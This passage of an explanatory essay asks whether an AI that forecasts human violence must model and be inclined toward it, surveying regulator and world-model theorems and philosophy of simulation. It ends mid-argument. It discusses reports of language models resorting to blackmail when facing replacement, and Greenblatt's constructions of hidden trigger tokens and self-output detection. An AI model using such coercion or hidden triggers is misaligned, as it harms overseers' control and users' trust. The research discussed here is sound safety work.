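# Does predicting human behaviour mean carrying it out inside? Prediction, simulation and disposition in AI systems

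## The claim, its steps and the terms it uses

AI systems can forecast what people will do, including whom they will side with and whom they will attack. In AI safety, the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, some people argue that a system that forecasts such behaviour well must contain a working version of it, and is therefore close to behaving that way itself. Others think that forecasting behaviour has little to do with carrying it out.

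Take an imagined case. A system receives several years of records from a village: who is related to whom, who works with whom, which families have lost cattle to the neighbours. One evening it names eleven men, gives a probability of 0.8 that they will set out together within three nights, and picks a hamlet across the river as their target. Two nights later the eleven men attack that hamlet. The next season the system does as well in other villages with other quarrels. An observer might conclude that the system has worked out how raids come about, that something like the plotting of a raid went on inside it, and that it could soon be plotting raids of its own. That conclusion takes four steps:

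1. The system predicts the behaviour well, also in new situations.
2. So it holds a generative model of the process behind the behaviour.
3. So using that model runs the process inside the system.
4. So the system is disposed, or easily made disposed, to behave that way.

Anyone can check step 1 by comparing the forecasts with the raids. Step 2 concerns what the system contains, step 3 what happens in it while it forecasts, and step 4 what it would do when nobody is asking for a forecast. One can accept the earlier steps and reject a later one. A sceptic about step 2 may suspect that the system has merely found a sign that comes before raids. Someone who accepts that it has a full model of raiding can still deny that any plotting takes place when the model runs. Someone who also accepts the plotting can argue that it only ever serves to produce a probability.

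### The terms, in the village

The system in the village is a *predictor*, meaning it assigns probabilities to what will happen next, given what it has observed. A *generative model* can produce new samples of the data it describes, as well as score samples it is given. If the system can write an account of a raid that never took place, with a believable grievance and party of men, it has a generative model of raids.

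A *mechanism model*, which is harder to obtain, has parts that correspond to the causes of the behaviour, so it stays right when someone changes those causes. Suppose the men always drum on the evening before they set out. A generative model can get nearly all its accuracy from the drumming. If the elders then ban drums, that model predicts no raid, but the men raid anyway. Statisticians distinguish P(raid | no drums), which is how often raids follow evenings that happen to be quiet, from P(raid | do(no drums)), which is how often they would follow if somebody silenced the drums. A mechanism model gets the second probability right because it has parts for the stolen cattle and for what cousins owe each other, and a ban on drums changes neither. The phrase "the process behind the behaviour" in step 2 refers to a mechanism model, whereas the drumming alone may be enough for good forecasts in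 familiar conditions. Step 1 therefore includes new situations, or what the field calls *distribution shift*, a change between the situations a system trained on and those it meets later.

*Simulation* means running a model step by step to see what the modelled thing would do. The system might start from one aggrieved man, compute whether his cousin would join him, then whether a third man would join them both, and continue until a party has formed or the plan has been dropped. *Instantiation* means being a real case of a process, rather than describing it or computing facts about it. The eleven men instantiate a coalition, which a list of their names would only describe. Step 3 treats the simulation as an instantiation. Nobody would accept that for the whole raid, because a raid includes physical acts, such as crossing a river, that don't happen inside the computer. The claim is worth debating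 for the parts of a raid that consist of handling information, such as judging who will follow whom and which household is least able to defend itself.

Step 4 depends on the difference between a *capability*, what a system can do if something directs it to, and a *disposition*, what it tends to do, unprompted, when the occasion arises. The village forecaster has a capability if it can draw up a roster and a route on request, and a disposition if it starts recruiting when someone puts it in charge of the village's messages during a quarrel. Researchers who measure AI behaviour usually call a disposition a propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction.

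Capabilities and propensities also need different measurement models. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from the standard model of a capability, in which the chance of success on a task climbs along an S-shaped curve as ability rises past the task's difficulty, so more ability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity, they multiply a rising curve by a falling one. This gives a hill-shaped curve, on which success is likely only while the tendency lies within a band. For example, a system offered a sure $10, an even chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500 can choose badly by being either too timid or too reckless. The team used instructions to push language models from six families towards either end of four tendencies. They could measure the shift, and their estimates from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others.

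That result is relevant to the words "easily made disposed" in step 4, because it means a written instruction can change a tendency. The tendencies were mild, however: risk aversion, introversion, a habit of answering without the needed knowledge, and a preference for red over blue. The later battery by Romero and colleagues extends the method to 28 propensities, including need for power and Machiavellianism, which are closer to raiding. So far, Romero and colleagues have checked the test questions but have not used them to estimate any system's propensities. When a second language model judged which range of a tendency each question called for, its answer matched the intended range exactly in 30.5% of cases and was within one level at both ends in 83.2%.

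### How a language model predicts, writes and acts

The systems at the centre of this dispute are language models, and they start out as predictors of text. In *pre-training*, developers feed a neural network (a large web of simple calculating units with adjustable connections) the opening of a book, a news article or a forum thread, and the network assigns a probability to every word or word-piece that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the connections to reduce a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next word. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69; a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Multiplying the successive probabilities gives the probability of a whole text:

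P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The network that comes out of this stage is a *base model*. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* why developers train a network to predict text even though their final goal is something else. To predict well, the network has to learn a great deal about whatever produced the text. For example, it needs a method for multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28. They also give a base model the start of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a post that he secretly wants himself. The model continues with David writing a lukewarm reference, which they think it could not do without modelling what David believes and wants. The story illustrates step 2 for language models but does not prove it, because published fiction has many characters like David, and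 the model could be copying them.

A base model outputs only probabilities for the next word. To produce text by *sampling*, a program draws one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text so far, and runs the network again. Every language model is a generative model by construction, because the probabilities used to score a sentence can also be used to produce one. Whether the network is also a mechanism model is an open question.

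When a base model predicts a text by sampling, it also produces a text of that kind. If its prompt ends with the raiders' leader sitting down to write to the headman across the river, the most accurate continuation is a threat. The sampled prediction is then a threatening letter, although nobody has sent it yet.

Developers turn a base model into an assistant partly in the same way. They lay out the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and sample the Assistant's next turn. One early method placed fourteen examples of helpful conversations before the user's question. Marks and colleagues point out that such a system is still a text predictor, set up so that a helpful continuation is the most likely. Developers also use *post-training*, which changes the network itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes its main forms as further training on chosen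 examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. A *persona* is a character, with traits and aims, that a language model can write as. David and the raiders' leader are personas, and so is the Assistant, which post-training refines. Marks and colleagues hold that an AI assistant's conduct follows largely from the Assistant's traits, a view they call the "persona selection model".

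For a model to act, developers must also surround it with software, known as scaffolding, that connects it to tools such as a web browser, a memory or a computer's controls. When the model's output contains a command in the right format, the software carries it out and feeds the result back as further text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting systems agents, since they pursue goals, often set by a user in ordinary language, with much less human help. If a messaging tool is attached, the software can send the line "tell the cousins to come tonight" to the cousins, whereas without the tool it is only a line in a story, even though the network may compute exactly the same thing in both cases.

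### What hangs on the answer

If all four steps hold, any system good at predicting human violence also contains the potential for it. A forecaster built to warn villages of violence would then itself be dangerous. General-purpose language models learn from a vast record of human conflict, so the danger would grow as they got better at prediction in general. The stakes are highest where an AI system might act against people's wishes and they could no longer stop it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names this loss of control as one of four systemic risks to assess and mitigate. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds that the evidence on the capabilities and propensities behind the risk is scattered and unevenly evaluated. Evidence about capability alone would settle little, because according to Romero-Alvarado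 and colleagues the risk rises when sufficient capability is combined with certain propensities. The four-step argument is meant to show that the propensity follows from the capability.

Military forecasting provides an older example of how close the two can be. *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) describes RAID, a system that forecast an enemy's goals, movements and deceptions, in its first phase up to thirty minutes ahead. Because each side's moves depend on the other's, RAID also had to estimate the friendly side's actions, and these estimates doubled as suggestions to the commander. Forecasting a fight therefore gave RAID some ability to plan one. The example is evidence of capability but not of disposition, because the commander decided whether to use the suggestions.

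Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, come closest to defending the argument for language models. They respond to surprise at reports that models resorted to blackmail in simulated tests. They start from the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory that people relate to one another in four basic ways: by sharing as a group, by rank, by even exchange, and by price or proportion. Text records all of these in friendly and coercive forms, and a model trained on text learns the whole range. On their account, blackmail combines the force of rank with pricing, since the victim pays for silence. They place it at the far end of a scale that also includes ultimatums, unequal treaties and take-it-or-leave-it contracts. A model that makes a threat when it has leverage and faces replacement is, on this view, generalising from what people have often done in that position.

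Sornette and colleagues grant that most recorded human dealings are cooperative and that models are therefore helpful by default. Post-training strengthens this default, but in their view it only changes the weight of different patterns without removing any, so high stakes or a lack of exits can bring out the coercive ones. They add that a model's capacity to represent a strategy does not mean it will use that strategy everywhere, which is an important caveat for step 4. Their argument is conceptual, and they explain existing reports without adding an experiment. They give a reason to expect threats under pressure but do not estimate how much pressure is needed or how often threats would occur.

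Their account also skips step 3, using imitation to get from step 2 to step 4. It requires only that the model has a statistical sense of what people do in a difficult situation, and that someone puts the model in that situation and treats its output as action. The model doesn't have to really plot.

*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* recommends against filtering whole classes of human behaviour, even ugly ones, out of training data, because this leaves blind spots that can cause failures in unfamiliar situations. It also recommends that developers document any such omissions.

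The opposite view is that forecasting a crime doesn't incline a system to commit one, just as studying earthquakes doesn't incline a seismologist to cause them. But a seismologist can't cause an earthquake by writing a forecast, whereas a language model's forecast of a threat already has the form of a threat. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio makes a better comparison in *Introducing LawZero*, the announcement of his non-profit safety organisation: "The psychologist can study a sociopath without acting like one." It is better because the psychologist could act like a sociopath but doesn't. However, the psychologist's character was formed before the study began, and a base model has no earlier character to fall back on.

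Bengio proposes changing how the predictor learns. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) takes the laws of physics as the model for a predictor, because they yield predictions without favouring any outcome. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops a design based on this idea. An ordinary language model trained on the sentence "we will burn the hamlet" learns to continue in the same voice. The proposed predictor would instead receive the sentence as a record that a certain man said it on a certain day. It would then have to estimate whether the men do intend to burn the hamlet, which is one possible explanation for why he said it. Training would never reward the predictor for what happens after someone uses its predictions, which removes the most direct way that training could teach it to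 steer events.

For this design, they prove that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error before training begins, and the factor by which training can raise that share. They argue that the share is tiny, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that the factor is modest. They do not measure either number on a working system. They also set out requirements for rewriting the training text but give no procedure for doing it.

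Bengio and colleagues concede much of what Sornette and colleagues claim about present-day models. They think it plausible that pre-training on human writing leads a model to imitate human drives, and that reinforcement learning from human approval makes this worse. But they reject the idea that prediction itself causes the problem. Their guarantee covers only the predictor, and they state that it does not rule out someone using the predictor as part of an agent. For example, a village council would create an agent if it connected its raid forecaster to a messaging tool and gave it a goal.

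## What mathematical results say an accurate predictor must contain

Step 2 is the inference from a record of good forecasts to a claim about what is inside the forecaster. If a theorem guaranteed that inference, we could know that the village forecaster had a model of raiding without examining its internals. Several theorems appear to provide this guarantee. They make different assumptions about what the system can do and set very different standards for what counts as a model, which causes most of the disagreement about them.

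### The good regulator theorem

The oldest result comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that controlling a system well requires building a model of it. From this they concluded that the brain must learn by forming models of its surroundings if it is to keep an organism alive efficiently.

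Conant and Ashby's set-up has three variables: the state of the system (S), the regulator's action (R) and the outcome (Z), which depends on the other two. For example, raiders can come by the ford, the bridge or the hills (S), a headman chooses where to post his watch (R), and he keeps or loses his cattle (Z). They count a regulator as successful when it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, as measured by the entropy H(Z) = −Σ P(z) log P(z), which is zero if the same outcome always occurs and grows as the outcomes spread out. They prove that the simplest regulator among those that reach the lowest possible entropy takes exactly one action for each state of the system, so R = h(S) for some function h.

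To prove this, suppose that when the raiders come by the ford, the headman sometimes does one thing and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes. If he always did whichever leads to the outcome that is already more common overall, the outcomes would be more lopsided and their entropy lower, so his original policy was not the best one. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives an example with three equally likely states. A regulator that tosses a coin in one of them produces one outcome with probability 5/6 and another with probability 1/6, for an entropy of 0.65 bits. If it instead always takes the action that leads to the more common outcome, that outcome follows every time and the entropy is zero. An optimal regulator might still vary its actions when this doesn't affect the outcome. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity and remove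 it, which leaves one action per state.

So the "model" in their title is the function h, and h can be constant. If the headman posts men at all three crossings every night and always keeps his cattle, he is an optimal regulator with no unnecessary complexity, and he counts as a model of the raiders without knowing anything about them. *A Straightforward Explanation* does not call such a regulator a model. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes the regulator observes the system's state directly, so a device that copies its input to its output would also qualify. Low entropy is also an odd standard of success, because a headman who loses his cattle every night meets it perfectly.

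Conant and Ashby conceded that some optimal regulators, the unnecessarily complex ones, are not models. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) conclude that Conant and Ashby's proof does not establish the claim in their paper's title, even on its own terms. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani (2024) argues that the definition of an internal model is so permissive that it covers systems that don't use one, so the theorem is no evidence that good performance needs one.

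Wentworth repairs the theorem by having information arrive in two rounds, so that the regulator has to store something in between. The headman, for example, might receive reports about the neighbours in the morning but learn only in the evening which decision he faces: whether to post a watch, move the herd or offer a marriage. He wants to remember as little as he can without ever choosing worse. Wentworth assumes that the possible decisions are varied enough that any two different assessments of the neighbours would call for different choices in at least one of them. The smallest sufficient memory then holds exactly the probabilities of the neighbours' possible states, given the morning's reports. If he stored less, he would choose worse on some evening, and storing more would not improve his choices. Most people would call that memory a model, though only of the facts that bear on the decisions.

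Virgo and colleagues instead change the meaning of "model". They call an agent a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states of agent and environment that the pair never leaves once inside. They prove that an observer can interpret any such agent's internal states as beliefs about which states of the environment are possible, and its reactions to sensory input as updates of those beliefs. The proof covers deterministic systems that change in discrete steps and needs no further assumptions. However, the beliefs depend on the observer's interpretation as much as on the agent, so a second observer might attribute different ones. The beliefs might also be trivial, which is how Virgo and colleagues account for the many artificial creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model inside them. Because the beliefs depend partly on the observer, the theorem is too weak for step 2,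 which requires the model to be in the forecaster whether or not anyone describes it that way.

### How much an optimal predictor must remember

Regulators act on the world, whereas the village forecaster only predicts. James Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity*, a modern commentary on Conant and Ashby, connects their work to computational mechanics, which studies how much information about the past a predictor needs for a given process. Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) proved the field's main results in *Computational Mechanics: Pattern and Prediction, Structure and Simplicity*.

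Shalizi and Crutchfield begin with all the possible pasts of a process whose statistics do not change over time. They put two pasts in the same group if both give the same probabilities for everything that might follow, and they call these groups *causal states*. Knowing which group the past belongs to is as useful for prediction as knowing the whole past. If a summary treats two pasts from different groups alike, it has to give the same forecast for both, and that forecast is wrong for at least one of them. Any other summary that predicts equally well must therefore keep the groups apart, so it needs at least as much memory.

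Suppose the raiders never go out on two successive nights, and that after any quiet night they go out with probability 1/2. A hundred-night record of such raids can take about 9 × 10²⁰ different forms. Only the last night matters for the forecast, though, so there are just two causal states, "quiet last night" and "raid last night". A raid always leads to a quiet night, and half of the quiet nights lead to a raid. If the process spends a share q of its time in the quiet state, it spends q/2 in the other. Since q + q/2 = 1, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3. The memory an optimal predictor needs is the entropy of those shares:

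−(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits

This memory improves the forecasts. A forecaster without it would give a probability of 1/3 every night and have an average penalty of 0.64, on the same negative-logarithm scale that developers use to train language models. One that remembers last night has an average penalty of 0.46, and so does one that remembers ten years of nights.

This calculation does not depend on why the raiders act as they do. They may rest after a raid because they are tired, because custom forbids a second outing, or because it takes a day to divide the cattle. Whether they go out after a quiet night may depend on the weather or on a long argument among eleven men. A predictor that simulated the whole argument would contain the required 0.918 bits and much more. The theorem allows this but does not require it, because the extra information would not improve the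 forecasts.

The name "causal states" is therefore a little misleading, since the grouping depends only on what the pasts predict. Suppose fresh men arrive from another village. Raids on successive nights become possible if the reason for the quiet nights was tiredness, but not if the reason was custom. The two-state predictor is a perfect generative model of the old record, but it is not a mechanism model, because no part of it corresponds to either reason.

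A defender of step 2 can fairly reply that this record contains unusually little information. A record that included conversations, debts and kinship would contain many more pasts that lead to different futures. If something the leader said yesterday reveals that he distrusts his cousin, and that distrust changes the odds of a raid tonight, an optimal predictor must register the distrust or something that stands in for it. Human writing is a very detailed record, so an optimal predictor of it would have to keep track of a great deal about what people believe and want. However, the theorem requires only that the predictor draw the right distinctions, however it arrives at them. It also does not strictly apply to a predictor that is merely good, which can merge pasts whose difference rarely matters.

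### Complex predictors for complex sequences

In *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg examined how complex a powerful predictor has to be. He used Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. He considered endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. A predictor learns such a sequence if, from some point on, it gets every next digit right. Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of roughly n or more.

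The proof builds a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of the predictor's output, so the predictor is always wrong. The program that generates this sequence is barely longer than the predictor, because it only has to run the predictor and flip its output. If the predictor were much simpler than n, this sequence would therefore be among those it was supposed to learn. In the village, the equivalent would be raiders who had a copy of the forecasting program and went out exactly on the nights for which it predicted peace.

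The theorem concerns predictors that can predict a whole class of sequences, so it doesn't follow that a good predictor of complicated people must be as complicated as they are. A single complex sequence can be easy to predict. For example, a million random digits followed by zeros forever make a complex sequence, yet a predictor that always answers "0" will be right from the million-and-first digit onwards. By the same reasoning, the complexity of a raider's mind matters to the forecaster only so far as it keeps affecting the record. Legg's result also concerns only the amount of complexity, so a predictor of complexity n need not resemble the program that generated the sequence.

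A second theorem in his paper shows that, for any consistent set of mathematical axioms, there is a level of complexity beyond which nobody can use those axioms to prove that a particular predictor can handle that complexity, even when it can. Very strong predictors can exist, but general mathematics gives little help in proving how strong a particular one is.

### From competent action to a world model

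The strongest recent theorem concerns agents. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask whether an agent could learn to handle many different tasks without learning how its environment works. They define a world model as an estimate, with limited error, of the probability that the environment moves from one given state to another when the agent takes a given action. They need this strict definition because the usual one is loose. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people apply the term to video generators and learned simulators, and that even a rule for choosing actions can be viewed as implicitly containing a world model.

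The result assumes an environment with finitely many states. The agent can fully observe the current state and can get from any state to any other. The probability that an action leads from one state to another does not change over time, and the agent has at least two actions. Its goal is either a sequence of sub-goals to achieve in order or a choice between several such sequences. The goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent is a fixed rule that takes in the goal and everything that has happened so far and returns an action.

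Such an agent need not be perfect. A *bounded goal-conditioned agent* has a failure rate d, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − d) times the best chance any agent could have. Theorem 1 then states that one can work out an estimate P̂ of each transition probability from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) ]

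For a transition with a true probability of 0.3 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.22 at a goal depth of 11, which isn't much use. At a depth of 101 it is at most about 0.07. Greater depth can also make up for poor performance. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one on goals of depth 1,001 still gives an error below 0.07.

In the proof, an observer offers the agent carefully chosen pairs of goals. Suppose an agent sends messages on the raiders' behalf, and one particular man answers a call to arms with probability 0.3. The observer asks the agent to choose between two goals for the next ten calls, that the man comes at most r times or that he comes more than r times. With r = 2, "more than twice" has a chance of about 0.62, so a competent agent picks that. With r = 3, "at most three times" has a chance of about 0.65, so the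 agent switches. If the agent always picks the likelier goal, the observer can infer from this switch that the man's probability of coming lies between roughly 0.26 and 0.35. More calls would narrow the range, and a higher failure rate would widen it, because the agent could then switch a little too early or too late. By repeating the procedure for every state and action, the observer can reconstruct the whole set of probabilities. Richens and colleagues conclude that the agent must already have contained this information.

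They also tried the method on agents trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the formula gives. This suggests the result does not depend on near-perfect agents, although the test environment was very small.

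The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the true probability is 0.01, the failure rate 0.1 and the depth 101, the error can be as large as 0.015. That is more than the probability itself, so an agent could meet the theorem's conditions while treating such an event as impossible. Raids and betrayals are usually rare compared with ordinary dealings, so an agent could be competent at everyday tasks without modelling them accurately.

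Theorem 2 covers agents that pursue only immediate goals, meaning that the desired state must come next. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the transition probabilities can be recovered from such an agent, even an optimal one. They construct an agent of this kind whose choices are optimal whatever the value of a given probability. To choose between two messages when it only wants to get a man to come out tonight, an agent needs to know which message works better, but not how often either works. Errors in the probabilities begin to matter once the agent has to compare long chains of events.

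A base model does not fit the theorem's definition of an agent, because it doesn't choose actions to reach set goals. It outputs its probabilities for the next word, so we can read them directly. Step 2 concerns whether the model contains a model of the people whose words it predicts, which Theorem 1 does not address. The theorem becomes more relevant when developers turn the model into an agent that carries out long tasks, although such an agent never observes the full state of its environment.

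Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. Agents may now choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a fair coin between the two goals every time would succeed at least half as often as the best agent while revealing nothing. Random choices also make the estimate somewhat worse. For a true probability of 0.3, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 201, the error bound is about 0.07, compared with 0.05 under the original theorem. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals, each offering a choice between only two sequences, are enough for agents that do not randomise.

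His other extension covers environments that the agent can observe only in part. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, a result he calls "somewhat counterintuitive". This is because Cifuentes states the goals in terms of the true, hidden states. An agent that reliably picks the likelier of two such goals must have information about the hidden probabilities, even if it can never tell whether it has succeeded. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it would not need to know the underlying world to be optimal. That caveat matters for systems that learn from text, because a raider's thoughts are hidden states and text prediction is scored only on the visible words.

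Both papers infer a predictive model from competent action, whereas the four-step argument needs the reverse inference. Richens and colleagues describe a triangle of model, goal and behaviour, in which any two determine the third, at least roughly. Planning derives behaviour from a model and a goal, while their theorem derives a model from behaviour and goals. A model alone determines neither the goal nor the behaviour. Given the same accurate probabilities of who will answer a call to arms, the raiders could assemble a party and the headman across the river could decide whom to win over with a gift. Richens and colleagues also state that their theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan.

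### Different models behind the same behaviour

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that often no amount of observation can reveal exactly which model a system has. They assume that the system has an internal model of causes and effects and always takes the action that is best according to that model. They also assume grounding, which means that the model is right about what each of the system's decisions leads to in its usual environment. They then ask whether someone observing the system in that environment can work out what it would do after someone interferes with the environment.

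Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. They write down two sets of equations, either of which could be the AI's internal model. Under both, treatment A gives a good outcome in 60% of the usual patients and treatment B in 40%. Both also imply the same relation between outcomes and blood pressure. Then the AI meets patients who take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a fixed, better level. Under the first set of equations, treatment A now succeeds in 80% of cases and treatment B in 20%. Under the second, treatment A succeeds in 40% and treatment B in 80%. The AI would choose treatment A for these patients if it had the first model and treatment B if it had the second, but an observer could not work out which model it had from any number of ordinary patients.

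Without any observations, the advantage that the AI expects from treatment A under the new conditions could be anything from −1 to +1. In this example, observation narrows that range to between −0.4 and +0.8. Bellot and colleagues give an exact criterion for when an observer can rule out a decision, and an observer is more likely to meet it if the new condition was already common in the usual environment. Decisions are hardest to rule out under an unusual interference, such as a ban on drums in a village that has always had them.

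This doesn't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues. Their method recovers how often one state follows another when the agent acts, which Bellot and colleagues take for granted when they assume grounding. The causal structure behind those frequencies remains unsettled. Richens and colleagues make a similar point about two features that change together, such as drumming and the gathering of men on the same evening. An agent can plan well from the joint probabilities without knowing which causes the other, but it would need to know this to cope after someone banned the drums.

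The strength of step 2 therefore depends on what "new" means in step 1. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent able to adapt to a sufficiently large range of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. This is the best mathematical support for step 2. A forecaster that stays accurate after the elders ban drums, after the stolen cattle come back and after two of the cousins fall out has very likely learned something about why raids happen. But the theorem requires success across a large set of changes, and accuracy in a handful of unfamiliar villages may not come close to that.

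### Good prediction without good generation

Language models add a further complication because developers use their predictions to produce text. Some researchers see a language model as a simulator that runs the characters and scenes it writes about. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects to this description in *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*. He prefers to call the models predictors, for two reasons.

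His first reason is that a prediction usually covers many possible sources at once. He gives the opening of a news story in which the American senator John McCain tends bar at a seedy nightclub. An early OpenAI model was quite confident that the text came from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, but it presumably could not identify which of the paper's writers wrote it, or when. Its probabilities for the next word therefore average over many writers and dates, and no single simulated writer would produce them. In the comments below the post, a defender of the simulator view replied that he had always thought of the model as simulating a distribution of possible worlds, which narrows as the text goes on. Greenblatt agreed that this was the correct reading of the original idea, but he thought it didn't match how people normally use the word "simulation".

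The second reason matters more for step 2. A model can predict text very well and still be bad at producing it. Greenblatt's demonstration starts from an existing language model and adds one new token, or unit of text, that never occurs in real writing. Until the token appears, the altered model gives it a probability of 1% at each step and reduces the other probabilities in proportion. Once it appears, the model repeats it for ever. The change barely worsens the model's score on real text, because each correct token keeps 99% of its former probability and the penalty rises by only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 per token. But when the model writes a text of 1,000 tokens by sampling, the new token has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996%, chance of appearing, so nearly every text of that length is one no human would have written. Developers could also train the model to do anything they liked after the token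 without changing its score on real text.

In that example the prediction score gets slightly worse. Greenblatt's other example avoids this by using a cryptographic hash, which is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to work backwards from. Suppose that in every training text, the first 30 tokens are the hash of the next 30, which are random. A model that reads such a text can check whether the two halves match. When the model writes one itself, it has to produce the hash first and then find 30 tokens that fit, which it can't do. After 60 tokens, the model can infer from a mismatch that it is reading its own output. Since the training texts never contain a mismatch, training on them doesn't constrain how the model behaves after one.

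Greenblatt grants that a perfect predictor would generate text with exactly the same distribution as its training data, but adds that every model is imperfect in practice. He also notes that the models of the time often fell into repetitive loops when they produced long texts, though he wasn't confident that this showed the same gap. Both of his constructions are artificial, and they are not evidence that ordinary training produces models with secret triggers. They do show that a model can have a low penalty on real text and still behave in almost any way when it generates long texts. A model could therefore predict human threats very well, word by word, and still write stories of raids that are far gentler or far more savage than real ones.

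### What a predictor has to hold

The theorems require the village forecaster to register the differences in the record that change the odds of a raid, so far as its accuracy depends on them. If it also stays accurate when people interfere with the causes of raids in many different ways, it must contain something that responds to those changes as the real causes do. The theorems allow it to represent a man's grudge as a grudge or as a number that rises and falls with it, to follow the raiders' discussion in detail or predict the result directly, and to serve any goal or none. They don't determine which of the many internal models that fit the same forecasts a network will learn. Finding that out takes experiments, such as those in which researchers train networks on planetary orbits or board games and then examine their internal workings.

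## When running a model of a behaviour counts as performing it

Suppose an examination of the village forecaster shows that step 2 holds. The system has parts that represent the stolen cattle, what the cousins owe each other and the leader's temper, and it reaches a forecast by working through how each man would respond to the others. Someone who accepts step 3 would add that a raid has been plotted inside the machine. Whether that is right depends partly on what counts as plotting.

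### Storms and sums

The best-known reason for doubt comes from the philosopher John Searle, who saw no more reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand anything than to expect a simulated rainstorm to make someone wet. He did not think more detail would help. He imagined a program that reproduces every nerve-cell firing in the brain of someone following a story, then replaced the computer with a man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. This system would reproduce the whole pattern of firings, but Searle thought it absurd to say that the man, the pipes or the two together understood the story. He believed that thought depends on the biochemistry of brains, as milk depends on the biochemistry of lactation, and that a program copies only the pattern.

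Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it, how it interacts with other states, and what behaviour it leads to. They therefore reject the comparison with a simulated storm, which gets nothing wet because it contains no water. Some activities consist entirely of a pattern of steps, so a program that simulates a pocket calculator key by key does add up the shopping bill. If thinking is also an activity of this kind, a good enough simulation of it would count as thinking.

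Searle accepted that his desk adding machine could calculate, though he denied that it understood the figures. That may be enough for the four-step argument, because an attacker can use a list of the weakest households across the river whether or not the machine that made it understands what a household is. We can therefore set aside whether the machine understands and ask which parts of a raid it would carry out by simulating them, as with a sum, and which it would only model, as with a storm.

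A system that forecasts a raid does not carry out the crossing or the attack, just as a computer that simulates a storm makes nothing wet. Choosing the target is closer to addition, which a computer actually performs when it simulates someone adding. If the raiders compare hamlets by distance, dogs and armed men, and the forecaster makes the same comparison to predict their choice, both have done the same calculation. A pledge between two cousins is a less clear case. It binds two people who can hold each other to it, whereas a record of the pledge in the forecaster's memory binds nobody. If the system simulates both cousins separately and lets them bargain, a functionalist could say that the simulated cousins have bound each other, but they have bound no one outside the simulation.

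The leader's desire for the cattle is an even harder case, and here functionalism counts partly against step 3. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) review the main theories of belief and desire, including an influential one from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The leader's desire makes him send for his cousins. In the forecaster, the number that represents his desire raises the forecast probability of a raid but does nothing to obtain any cattle. By Stalnaker's standard, the forecaster doesn't want the cattle, however closely its number follows the leader's feelings, and at most it contains a simulated leader who wants simulated cattle.

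### The same forecasts from a table

Even where a forecaster could do the raiders' calculation, it might get the answer another way. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses as sensibly as a person but only looks up its replies. Its memory holds every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with the exchange so far and prints the next line from it.

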